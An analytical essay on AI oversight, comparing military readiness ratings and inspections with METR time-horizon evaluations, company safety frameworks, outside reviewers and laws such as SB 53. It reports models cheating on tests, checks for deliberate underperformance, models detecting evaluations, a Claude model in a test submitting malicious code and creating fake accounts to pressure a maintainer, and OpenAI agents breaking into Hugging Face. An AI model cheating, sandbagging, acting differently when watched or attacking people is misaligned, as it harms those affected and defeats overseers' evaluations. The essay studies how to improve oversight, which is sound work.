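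METR also revises its method, as any good research group would. When it updated its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". In March, METR (2026) described correcting a modeling mistake, which had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Either change could decide whether a company just below the trigger had to stop, though neither matters much to a researcher studying the long-term trend. The meaning of an objective metric can therefore change while its name stays the same, as it can with a C-rating.

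### Three ways a number can fail

An objective metric can still be inaccurate if someone games it. In most AI capability tests, the company has a reason to want a low score. It could get one by giving the model poor tools or too little computing time, and METR checks whether its own test runs had enough. A model can also distort its own score. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is. The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, which would have been more dangerous. METR now searches its test runs for cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before settling the score.

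**The metric is accurate but measures the wrong thing.** METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. AI companies can train models especially well on such tasks because training can reward correct answers automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how models did on work that requires more judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

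The gap also appears inside AI companies. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is roughly seven to 14 times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, where estimates of METR's horizon were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those ratios are less certain than direct measurements would be, because they depend on converting other benchmark scores into time horizons. Still, a halt tied to METR's number could come long before AI can do two months of ordinary research.

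How much this matters depends on the threshold. It is easy to check whether a cyberattack works, so a test in which a model attacks real software comes close to measuring the danger itself. A model that replaces a company's researchers must also choose which questions to study, and no automatic test can score that choice quickly.

A test can measure a model only if the model fails some of it. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the pace METR measured in November, progressing from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about 13 months. The interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the suite. A month later, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*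 that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. By May, METR was labeling measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It has since added longer tasks, but at the current pace horizons will double more than three times in the next year.

The military bands also have a limited range, since they cannot distinguish 90% strength from 100%. This rarely matters, because a unit with 90% of its people can usually fight. The limit matters more in AI, because the danger is at the top of the scale, where the tests stop distinguishing between levels of capability.

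Even within a test's range, equal steps on the scale may not be equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for a model as those that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters for thresholds for the speed of progress. If horizons grew quickly in the past partly because those steps were easy, they overstate the past pace of progress and understate a later acceleration.

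### Publishing the score with the grade

The simplest remedy for the band problem is to publish the raw result along with the grade. If Anthropic had published the leading indicator that implied a factor of 1.97 in August, readers would have seen how close the company might be to its threshold, whether or not they trusted its judgment.

Openness also lets outsiders check a metric. METR publishes the analysis code and raw data for its time horizons, and both Fithian and ErnestScribbler found weaknesses in the measurements that were not visible in the headline number. ErnestScribbler has also asked for more data, to check whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. METR can release the scores without spoiling the test by keeping some of the tasks private.

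| Failure | Does publishing raw results help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Someone games the number | Partly, because readers can look for odd patterns | Reading samples of the test runs; reporting a second number that would expose the trick |
| It measures the wrong thing | Very little | Comparing scores with results in real work |
| The test runs out of range | Yes, because readers can see that the model passed nearly everything | Adding harder tasks; reporting that the test found no upper limit |

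Raw results also need an explanation. The quarterly reports to Congress contained plenty of data, but readers could not tell what a large maintenance backlog meant for any unit. An AI company should explain which threshold each score relates to, what score would have changed its decision, and how uncertain the result is.

Metrics are also more useful for prompting a review than for deciding whether a model is safe. OpenAI already uses its preset scores this way. A stricter version would require a full review whenever a model passes the set score, but would never treat a lower score as proof that the model is safe, because gaming and poor testing could still hide a danger. The drawback is that once models pass every test, they all trigger a review, and the company is back to relying on judgment.

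Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep a score secret, such as protecting research methods from competitors, but they can still disclose that the score exists. When Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in its November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could then see what kinds of evidence were missing, even without the numbers.

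## Does independent inspection correct self-ratings?

During the Second World War, the US Army sent 89 combat divisions and hundreds of smaller units overseas. At first, the commanders who organized and trained these units also reported on their readiness, and in 1942 some units went overseas unready. In January 1943 the War Department made an outside inspection a standard step before departure. Experienced officers from the Inspector General's Department visited each unit and reported to the General Staff. According to Brinkerhoff and Morton, the Army sent no more unready units overseas after that.

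### Why the wartime inspections worked

The inspectors had not trained the units they judged, so a poor result did not reflect on them. They also applied standards that the War Department had set. Every soldier, for example, had to have finished basic training and fired the required course with his main weapon. Units took tests at each stage of training, and the Army made some of these harder as it learned from the fighting. After inspections in early 1944 found that many service troops could not do their jobs properly, the Army introduced tests for each specialty, with written and practical parts.

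The inspectors could also get faults fixed. An officer from Army Ground Forces, the command that trained combat units, accompanied them and could telephone the headquarters responsible for a problem. From the fall of 1944, any of the command's units that the inspectors found unsatisfactory had 24 hours to report its faults, what it was doing to fix them, and whether it could fix them before its departure date.

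Senior commanders badly wanted their units to pass. In peacetime, such pressure led officers to inflate ratings. But a wartime commander did not write the rating that counted, so the surest way to improve it was to improve the unit. The Second Army, for example, sent two staff officers to help each division that had orders to move, and they stayed until the division left.

The January 1943 reform changed more than inspection. It also gave departing units priority for people and equipment, and required supply agencies to fill the units' needs 45 days before they moved. The worst equipment shortages also ended after 1943. Brinkerhoff and Morton do not count the unready units before or after the reform, so their account cannot show how much of the improvement came from the inspectors. "Ready" also had a limited meaning. The Army wanted every division to take part in large maneuvers before it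 left, but from 1943 there was often no time.

Outside inspection could also work in peacetime if somebody acted on the findings. In 1948 the Air Force's chief of staff doubted the readiness of Strategic Air Command, which flew the country's nuclear bombers, and asked the aviator Charles Lindbergh to investigate. Lindbergh spent several months visiting and flying with its units and reported on September 14 that the crews were inadequately trained. A week later the Air Force replaced the head of the command with Curtis LeMay, who relied on inspections and frequent exercises.

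### Too expensive to do every month

The 1976 Army War College team agreed that outsiders make better judges. Drawing on measurement theory, it wrote that self-reports are more open to bias and distortion than any other type of report. But the Army needed regular updates from its units, and the team thought using outside evaluators for this would be "prohibitively expensive in resources". So it recommended keeping the commanders' reports and designing them to limit bias.

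A rough calculation supports the team's view of the cost. About 10,000 units were reporting in 2000. Suppose four inspectors need three days per unit, or 12 working days in total. Inspecting every unit every month would take 1.44 million working days a year, or about 6,300 full-time inspectors at 230 days each. Inspecting every unit once a year would take about 520 inspectors. Cost is therefore a much stronger objection to replacing the monthly reports with inspections than to checking them occasionally.

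It is weaker still for AI companies, because there are so few of them. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic used about 2.5 full-time people, or 27.5 weeks of work. Doing the same twice a year at twelve companies would take 660 weeks of work a year, or about 14 full-time people. The harder problem is probably finding 14 people who understand the evidence and have no ties to the companies, since the companies want to hire the same people.

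### Ships that knew the date

The Board of Inspection and Survey (INSURV) is much older than the Navy's readiness ratings. Congress created it in 1870 and passed legislation for it in 1882. The board inspects ships against Navy standards and gives each a score between 0 and 1. INSURV calls the inspection an "open-book test" because crews can read the standards beforehand. That is fair to the crews, and it does no harm if they respond by keeping the ship in good condition.

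For years, however, crews also knew the inspection date in advance. Navy Times' *The US Navy's aging surface fleet struggles* (2020) reported that they had time to borrow parts from other ships and make temporary repairs. Navy spokesperson Nicole Schwegman said the consistently good scores had turned out not to show the surface fleet's true condition. The independent inspector had measured the ships accurately, but on a day when they were unusually well prepared.

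Congress required inspections with "minimal notice" starting January 1, 2020. The U.S. Navy's *Annual INSURV Report* (2020) describes how the board tried several ways to do this, then chose four weeks' notice for most ships to limit disruption to training and operations. Littoral combat ships, a class of small warship, would at first get 90 days because the Navy had to arrange contracts. A crew could still borrow a part within four weeks, but probably couldn't hide years of poor maintenance.

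The board also inspected vessels too rarely, so a good score could be several years old. The law called for an inspection every three years "if practicable", and the Navy had used that phrase to justify inspecting surface ships every six years and some submarines every seven. When the Navy adopted the three-year interval for all vessels in October 2019, 180 of the 356 vessels subject to inspection were already overdue.

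Changes in inspection scores are weak evidence of the new rule's effect. Surface ships' average scores fell between 2017 and 2020, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy's Surface Fleet Surveys Indicate Decline in Readiness*. But the fall began well before the rule took effect, and in 2019 the average was still within the normal variation of the previous six years. The board also inspected 36 surface ships in fiscal 2019, twice as many as the year before, so the mix of ships may have changed. To measure the effect of notice, the Navy would have to choose ships at random, warn half of them and inspect the rest without warning. The difference in average scores would show how much preparing for an inspection raises them.

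Secrecy can also weaken an inspection. Several ships and submarines failed in 2008, and the Navy stopped releasing the results later that year. CSBA's *CNO* reports the official explanation that the decision protected security and was unrelated to the failures. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain and defense analyst, asked what had changed in 2008, since the reports had been unclassified throughout the Cold War. The Navy's reason is plausible, because an enemy could learn a ship's weaknesses from its report. But the timing invited suspicion, and the public lost its only independent check on the Navy's account. By 2020 the law required an annual report that the Navy could release in full. For ships in service, it gives average scores by group, which show a trend without exposing any single ship.

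### The Air Force drops surprise visits and brings them back

During the Cold War, the Air Force held surprise operational readiness inspections, in which a squadron had to assemble, load its aircraft and set off on a combat mission. Specially trained inspectors judged the squadron against Air Force-wide standards, and the result affected its commander's career. Brinkerhoff and Morton report a general view that these inspections kept units ready, but give no measurements.

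By 2000 the Air Force had stopped the surprise inspections because, on top of many small operations abroad, they were driving people out of the service. That same year the commandant of the Marine Corps, General James Jones, ordered that inspections be unannounced where possible, because he expected them to be more candid and therefore more accurate.

The Air Force went further in 2013, when it combined readiness and compliance checks into one continuous inspection and made the commander of each wing (a group of squadrons with a base of its own) responsible for most of it. Until then, a senior headquarters had visited each wing every two years, according to Chevalier's *Changing the way we inspect*. Colonel Robert Hyde, the Air Force's director of inspections, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Process Revamped* that a senior commander would now tell the wing commander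 to inspect the wing and report how ready it was.

Air Force Global Strike Command reasonably complained that the old system had created an "unhealthy reliance" on periodic outside inspections. Airmen spent much of their time preparing for inspectors, which they called "painting the grass". This is an argument against announced visits, since airmen can't prepare for a visit they don't expect. But the Air Force had already given up surprise visits because of the strain, so it now gave up much of the outside judgment too, and wing commanders again had to grade their own wings.

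In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it would bring back surprise inspections. Task & Purpose's *Air Force to bring back 'no-notice' combat readiness inspections* and the Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Plans No-Notice Readiness Review* (2026) reported that the service had just cut its scheduled readiness reviews from four a year to one. Lieutenant General Scott Pleus said that if a unit fails, "that is a commander's fault".

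This gives commanders a strong reason to keep their units ready every day. It may also be unfair, because a commander cannot train a crew that headquarters keeps at sea or repair an aircraft without parts. The wartime inspectors handled this better by asking which headquarters could fix the problem. Commanders who expect blame for shortages they did not cause will have more reason to hide those shortages in the monthly reports that inspectors do not see.

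### Inspection results that never reached the rating

An inspection corrects a self-rating only if someone compares the two, and UNITREP, the joint reporting system of the early 1980s, did not require anyone to do so. All four services tested their units in inspections or exercises, but they did not forward the results to the Joint Staff or the Secretary's office, and the results did not directly affect the C-ratings. A squadron could do badly in a surprise inspection and still report C-1.

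The separation persisted. By 2000 the Joint Staff, the Army and the Navy relied entirely on readiness reports for their assessments. The Marine Corps did inspect, but until that year its inspectors checked only whether a unit had filled in its readiness report according to the rules, not whether the unit was ready.

At the Army's large training centers, outside observers criticize units frankly and at length. The Army treats these critiques as training and has kept them separate from readiness ratings so that commanders will not fear the consequences of a poor performance. A unit that expects a grade may avoid anything difficult. This reasoning is sound for training, but the separation leaves the ratings unchecked. The Army could keep the critiques private and still have inspectors check the ratings of a few randomly chosen units each month.

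### Who inspects AI companies now

METR has looked more closely at AI companies' own findings than any other outsider. It depends on each company for access, and it can publish an unwelcome conclusion but cannot make the company act on it.

Some governments inspect AI models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, some before release. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. Neither institute began with the power to block a release, but a company may still act quickly on what they find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent and that the company fixed them within one business day.

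The Navy's board has more influence over new ships than these institutes have over new models. Private shipyards build the ships, and the board tests each one before recommending whether the Navy should accept it. The shipyard must meet its contractual obligations before delivery. This arrangement works because the Navy is the only customer. An AI company sells to millions of people, none of whom can delay a release until an inspector is satisfied.

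### When Anthropic must accept a reviewer

Anthropic is unusual in having written rules for external review of its risk reports. The July 2026 version of its policy requires a review when a report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its AI research threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted", so that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each independently decide that the redactions meet this standard.

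The first condition is harder to meet, and Williams and Freund call it a very high bar. It also makes the outside review depend on the company's own rating, so a company that underrates its model does not trigger the review, even though that is when a reviewer would be most useful. By contrast, the wartime Army inspected every departing unit, including those whose commanders were sure they were ready.

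It is unclear whether the condition now holds. Anthropic relied on expected progress when it announced in November that it had met the threshold. The review rule applies to models, so Anthropic could argue that no current model triggers it.

The Trust can get around this problem. On April 29, 2026, Anthropic authorized the Trust to request an external review of any risk report, whatever the models' capabilities, and to approve or reject the reviewers. Before that, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about whom to choose. The company still proposes the reviewers, and reviews the Trust requests may be private. Even so, this is the most important change to the review rules since version 3.0, because a body other than the company's management can now start an inspection.

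The rules on independence are fairly strict. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and anyone above them may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The reviewer's income and reputation should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable.

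Since July, Anthropic has been able to split a report among several outside reviewers, as long as every section has at least one reviewer. This lets a biologist review the section on weapons. But it could also mean that no outsider reads the whole report, and reviewers could then miss a weakness in one section that matters only because of a claim in another.

A bigger weakness is that the review can come too late. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. By then the models may already be in use. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees a report, and may later require this. Army inspectors saw a unit before it sailed, when the Army could still keep it at home.

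### Auditors by the end of December

Six companies will soon have another kind of inspector. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

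The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors can use that month to learn how a company works, but they cannot yet tell it whether it meets the standards. The wartime inspectors began with standards that applied to every unit, so their findings were comparable.

The Army's history also suggests that inspectors' work depends on whom they report to. In the 19th century, the Army's inspector general focused on training and readiness for war when he answered to the Army's top general, but mostly audited accounts and investigated misconduct when he answered to the Secretary of War. If the new auditors report to a company's lawyers, they may spend their time checking whether the company followed its procedures. Those checks are useful, but a company can follow every procedure and still misjudge its model, just as an unready Marine Corps unit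 could submit a perfectly completed report.

| Inspector | Who chooses the inspector | Standard | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army inspectors, from 1943 | War Department | Army-wide training and deployment rules | The unit must fix the fault before it leaves |
| METR | METR and the company agree | METR's own methods, often applied to the company's threshold | METR can publish; the company decides what to do |
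| UK and US institutes | Governments, with the company's cooperation | The institutes' own tests | The company decides what to do |
| Reviewers under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Whether the risk report's evidence and reasoning are sound | Reviewers publish comments; Anthropic's executives decide |
| Auditors under the accord | The company | Minimum standards due January 31, 2027 | The commitments are voluntary |

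The AI inspectors are most like the wartime inspectors in having no stake in the result, at least where a government or the Trust has a say in choosing them. They differ most from the wartime inspectors in the last column of the table.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An inspector who cannot order employees to talk depends on their willingness to do so. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

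The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A person whose job is to talk to an evaluator can share something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who embarrass it. To decide between the accounts, we would need to know what the three shared, what the rules said, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published 13 days after the announcement, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. Outsiders could therefore still reach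 and publish findings that were unwelcome to the company.

The dismissals may still make inspection harder. An employee who is unsure which facts are safe to mention will probably mention fewer of them, even if OpenAI's account is correct. Companies could reduce this effect by writing down in advance what staff may tell an evaluator. In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation if they report violations of it, and bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. It makes no equivalent promise to employees who answer a reviewer's questions.

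### When a model suspects a test

An AI model can also notice that it is being inspected, and this "evaluation awareness" has become common. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, so the trend is not limited to Anthropic.

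The 96% figure measures suspicion. It does not show that the model behaved differently because of it, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases where it does not suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it suspects a share *s* of cases, its rate of misbehavior is

10% × (1 − *s*).

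In tests, where *s* is 96%, the rate is 0.4%. If the model suspects a test in only 20% of real tasks, the rate in real use is 8%, 20 times what the evaluators saw. But if it suspects a test just as often in real use, the test result is accurate. Evaluators therefore need to measure suspicion in both settings.

An accident at the UK institute shows how hard it is to separate good behavior from caution. In a test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and the institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, which suggests that Mythos 5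 did not attack simply because it thought the target was fictional.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. The models may have become safer, or they may have attacked less because they detected the test. The Navy's scores from the years of announced visits are ambiguous in the same way, since a high score could come from a well-kept ship or from a month of hurried repairs.

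Testing a model differs from an announced ship inspection in several ways. A crew that knows the date makes repairs, some of which last, whereas a model that suspects a test changes only what it does in that conversation. Withholding the date does not help, because the model infers the test from the scenario. The equivalent of a surprise inspection would be a test that looks like ordinary work, but the UK institute found that making a test that realistic can be dangerous.

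Ship inspections also mostly test what a ship can do. If a crew launches a missile during an announced inspection, the ship can launch a missile. Similarly, a model's success on a test of dangerous capability is evidence of the ability, whether or not the model recognized the test. A failure is less conclusive, because a model that recognized the test could have underperformed on purpose. Alignment tests are meant to show what a model will do when nobody is checking, so a good result is much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested.

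AI evaluators have an advantage over the Navy because they can run the same model through the same scenario a thousand times, change a single detail, and see whether its behavior changes. They can also read its reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but the measured rate of suspicion will be too low if some suspicion doesn't appear in the reasoning.

Surprise inspections can still work on the company's own safeguards, which do not recognize a test the way a model might. An outside group could send dangerous requests to a product already on sale, from ordinary accounts and at random times, and record how many get through. Such tests might have found the gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers long before eleven months had passed. The testers would need the company's permission in advance, but the staff who run the safeguards would not have to know when to expect the requests.

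## Do standardized definitions and legal duties hold a rating steady?

Inspectors can compare two units only if both use the same definitions. In 1979 the Defense Department tried to standardize them through its UNITREP reporting system, which set common percentages for all the services but left some items optional. Two decades later, Tillson and colleagues still found that the same rating could mean different things in different units, even though Congress had by then made accurate readiness reporting a legal duty. AI companies now have legal duties too, but these mostly require each company to follow definitions it wrote itself.

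### A legal duty that ran years late

In October 1998, Congress ordered the Department of Defense to set up a comprehensive readiness reporting system, partly because official reports contradicted what military personnel in the field were saying. The system had to be objective, accurate and timely, and to apply uniformly across the department. Congress left the department to design the measures.

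| Date | State of the new system | Deadline or expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | Congress orders it | April 2000 |
| March 2003 | "Only a concept", according to GAO | 2007 |
| September 2009 | Partly in use | 2014 |

In the six and a half years between the two GAO reviews, the completion date slipped by seven years. In 2003, GAO recommended a plan with measurable goals and yearly updates to Congress. The department replied that it already had milestones and needed no further planning. In 2009, GAO found that the system's requirements were still changing and that its testers had no well-defined plans. No department-wide body oversaw the project until April 2009.

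The services also differed in how they reported. As of May 2009, the Army and Navy had built links to the new system, DRRS, while the Marine Corps still told its units to report only in the old one.

GAO also concluded that the measures in DRRS were less objective and precise than the old ones, and no more timely. They were less objective and precise partly because DRRS asked a better question. Judging whether a unit can do its mission takes more judgment than counting its trucks. GAO did not check the ratings against units' real condition, so its review does not show that DRRS was less accurate. DRRS also produced information that Congress had not received before, such as whether regional commands could carry out their major war plans.

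The legal duty did not prevent one of the new grades from later changing its meaning. In 2004 the department defined "qualified yes" as the grade for a unit that had not demonstrated a task, but whose commander believed it could do the task under most conditions. Under the later definition, described earlier, the unit can do all or most of the task under most conditions. The grade has therefore changed from indicating missing evidence to indicating partial ability.

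The latest evidence concerns the data behind the ratings. In March 2026, GAO told a Senate subcommittee that the department had yet to carry out more than 150 of nearly 200 recommendations on readiness. Most concern problems such as maintenance and housing, so the total is weak evidence about reporting. But GAO had also found that the Navy's crewing data were too unreliable to show the true gaps in skills and experience. The Navy did not track how many sailors were assigned to a ship but unavailable for duty, for example because they were ill or on loan to another ship.

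Suppose a ship needs 300 sailors and has 276 assigned, 30 of whom are unavailable. It has 92% of its crew if all assigned sailors count, which rates P-1 on the 1979 scale, but only 82%, or P-2, if unavailable sailors are excluded. A rule can specify which count to use, but nobody can apply it without the data for that count.

### One threshold, nine definitions

AI companies have no common scale. METR records that all nine companies with capability thresholds in December 2025 had a threshold for help with biological weapons. The table compares each company's lowest such threshold that would require strong safeguards. Some of these thresholds also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

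| Company and label | Who receives the help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Not stated in the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
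| Amazon, Critical | Non-experts | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Microsoft, High | People with medium skills, or experts working on a new threat | Develop and deliver a weapon | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta, outcome 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Succeed at complex laboratory work | Whether AI "uniquely" makes it possible |
| Magic | Non-experts, or experts working on a new threat | Synthesize a dangerous agent | Not stated in the threshold |
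| G42 | A person with only introductory biology | Develop a weapon | Not stated in the threshold |
| xAI | Anyone who asks | Get answers to at least one in 20 restricted questions | Not applicable |

Most of these definitions reflect the same fear, that a model could let an amateur do what now takes an expert, but they differ in ways that could change a finding. Anthropic's threshold requires help with both making and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's requires only help with making one. Google DeepMind's is based on expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try. xAI's measures what the model will answer rather than its underlying knowledge, so better refusals would keep a very capable model below the threshold.

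The last column may matter most. Suppose that out of 100 amateurs, one would succeed with the tools of 2021, four with today's public tools, and five with a new model. The model adds four successes compared with the 2021 tools, but only one compared with today's. OpenAI could reasonably find that the model had crossed its threshold while Amazon found that it had not, even if both ran the same experiment and trusted the results.

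A baseline that moves with public tools also makes a threshold harder to reach as those tools improve. If other companies' AI models count as public tools, each release makes the next model look less dangerous by comparison. A fixed baseline avoids this but gets harder to test against over time because researchers have to recreate how people worked before they had AI.

Companies also use the same label for different thresholds. Amazon's "Critical" threshold is close to OpenAI's "High". OpenAI reserves "Critical" for a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process without a person. Someone who read that Amazon had a Critical model and OpenAI had a High one might rank them in the wrong order. The military services had the same problem before 1979 because each chose its own criteria for the common readiness categories.

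### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve companies' frameworks on the same 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it, 25% if the framework partially addresses it, and 100% if the framework meets it to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The four groups of criteria count equally toward the total.

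| Group of criteria | Best company | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

The last column combines the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scores 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 0% and 80%, each averages 40%, but a company that copied the better performer on each criterion would score 80%. By this measure, a typical company could triple its score by adopting only commitments that competitors have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries.

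The low totals look worse than they are, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark from industries with decades of practice. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Anthropic's total is one percentage point higher than OpenAI's. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one score from 50% to 75% would add about 0.4 percentage points, so three borderline judgments could close the gap. G42 came third with 24%, and SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write G42's framework. The ranking also depends on what the scorers read. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, but a separate assessment that looked beyond the frameworks gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

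The study's ranking is less useful than its finding that AI frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. In other high-risk industries, a company states its "risk tolerance", the most risk it will accept, in terms of probability and severity, then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the protection against it. Every AI company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. The companies also use different names for the document, such as "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework".

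This new vocabulary makes it hard for readers to tell when "acceptable" has come to mean something looser. If a company instead writes that it will accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, readers will notice when the figure becomes one in 1,000. The companies' best defense is that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities for AI, and a made-up number would only look rigorous. But the study also gave credit for a tolerance described in words, such as a scenario the company would not accept, which doesn't require a probability.

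### What the laws fix

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by a model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law also prohibits companies from making misleading statements about their compliance.

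A California Assembly committee amended the bill to require developers to include capability thresholds, but the law lets each company define and assess its own thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

| Rules | What they fix | What they leave to the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The size of a catastrophe; the duty to publish a framework and follow it | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
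| RAISE Act (New York) | The duty to publish a framework and follow it | Most of its substance, and checking compliance |
| EU code of practice | Four risks to cover; measurable risk tiers | Where each tier begins |
| White House accord | Minimum standards for internal controls, due January 31, 2027 | Whether to take part, because the accord is voluntary |

The EU code comes closest to standardizing the thresholds. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the code, which covers weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define "measurable" tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. Anthropic had made a similar promise, to define the next level in advance, but withdrew it in March 2025. The code does not specify where to set the tiers, so two companies could comply fully and still rate the same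 model differently.

A legal definition can also conflict with a company's own. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where the threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI's separate document for legal compliance may reconcile the two definitions.

Anthropic also has two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that it published shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls the newer document much thinner and says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues, but Stelling and colleagues also judged the older policy more comprehensive. If the law binds Anthropic only to the newer document, the company can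 revise the detailed promises in the older one without breaking the law.

Any law that makes companies keep their own promises has this weakness, because a company that promises less has less to violate. The penalties may also be too small to change many decisions. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. The total could be much larger if each day or each model counts as a separate violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what a violation is.

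OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before it passed, but a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it argued that the law should go further. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI may be motivated by safety, competition or both, but its motives don't show whether stricter rules would be good policy.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

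The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published a system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it had treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required.

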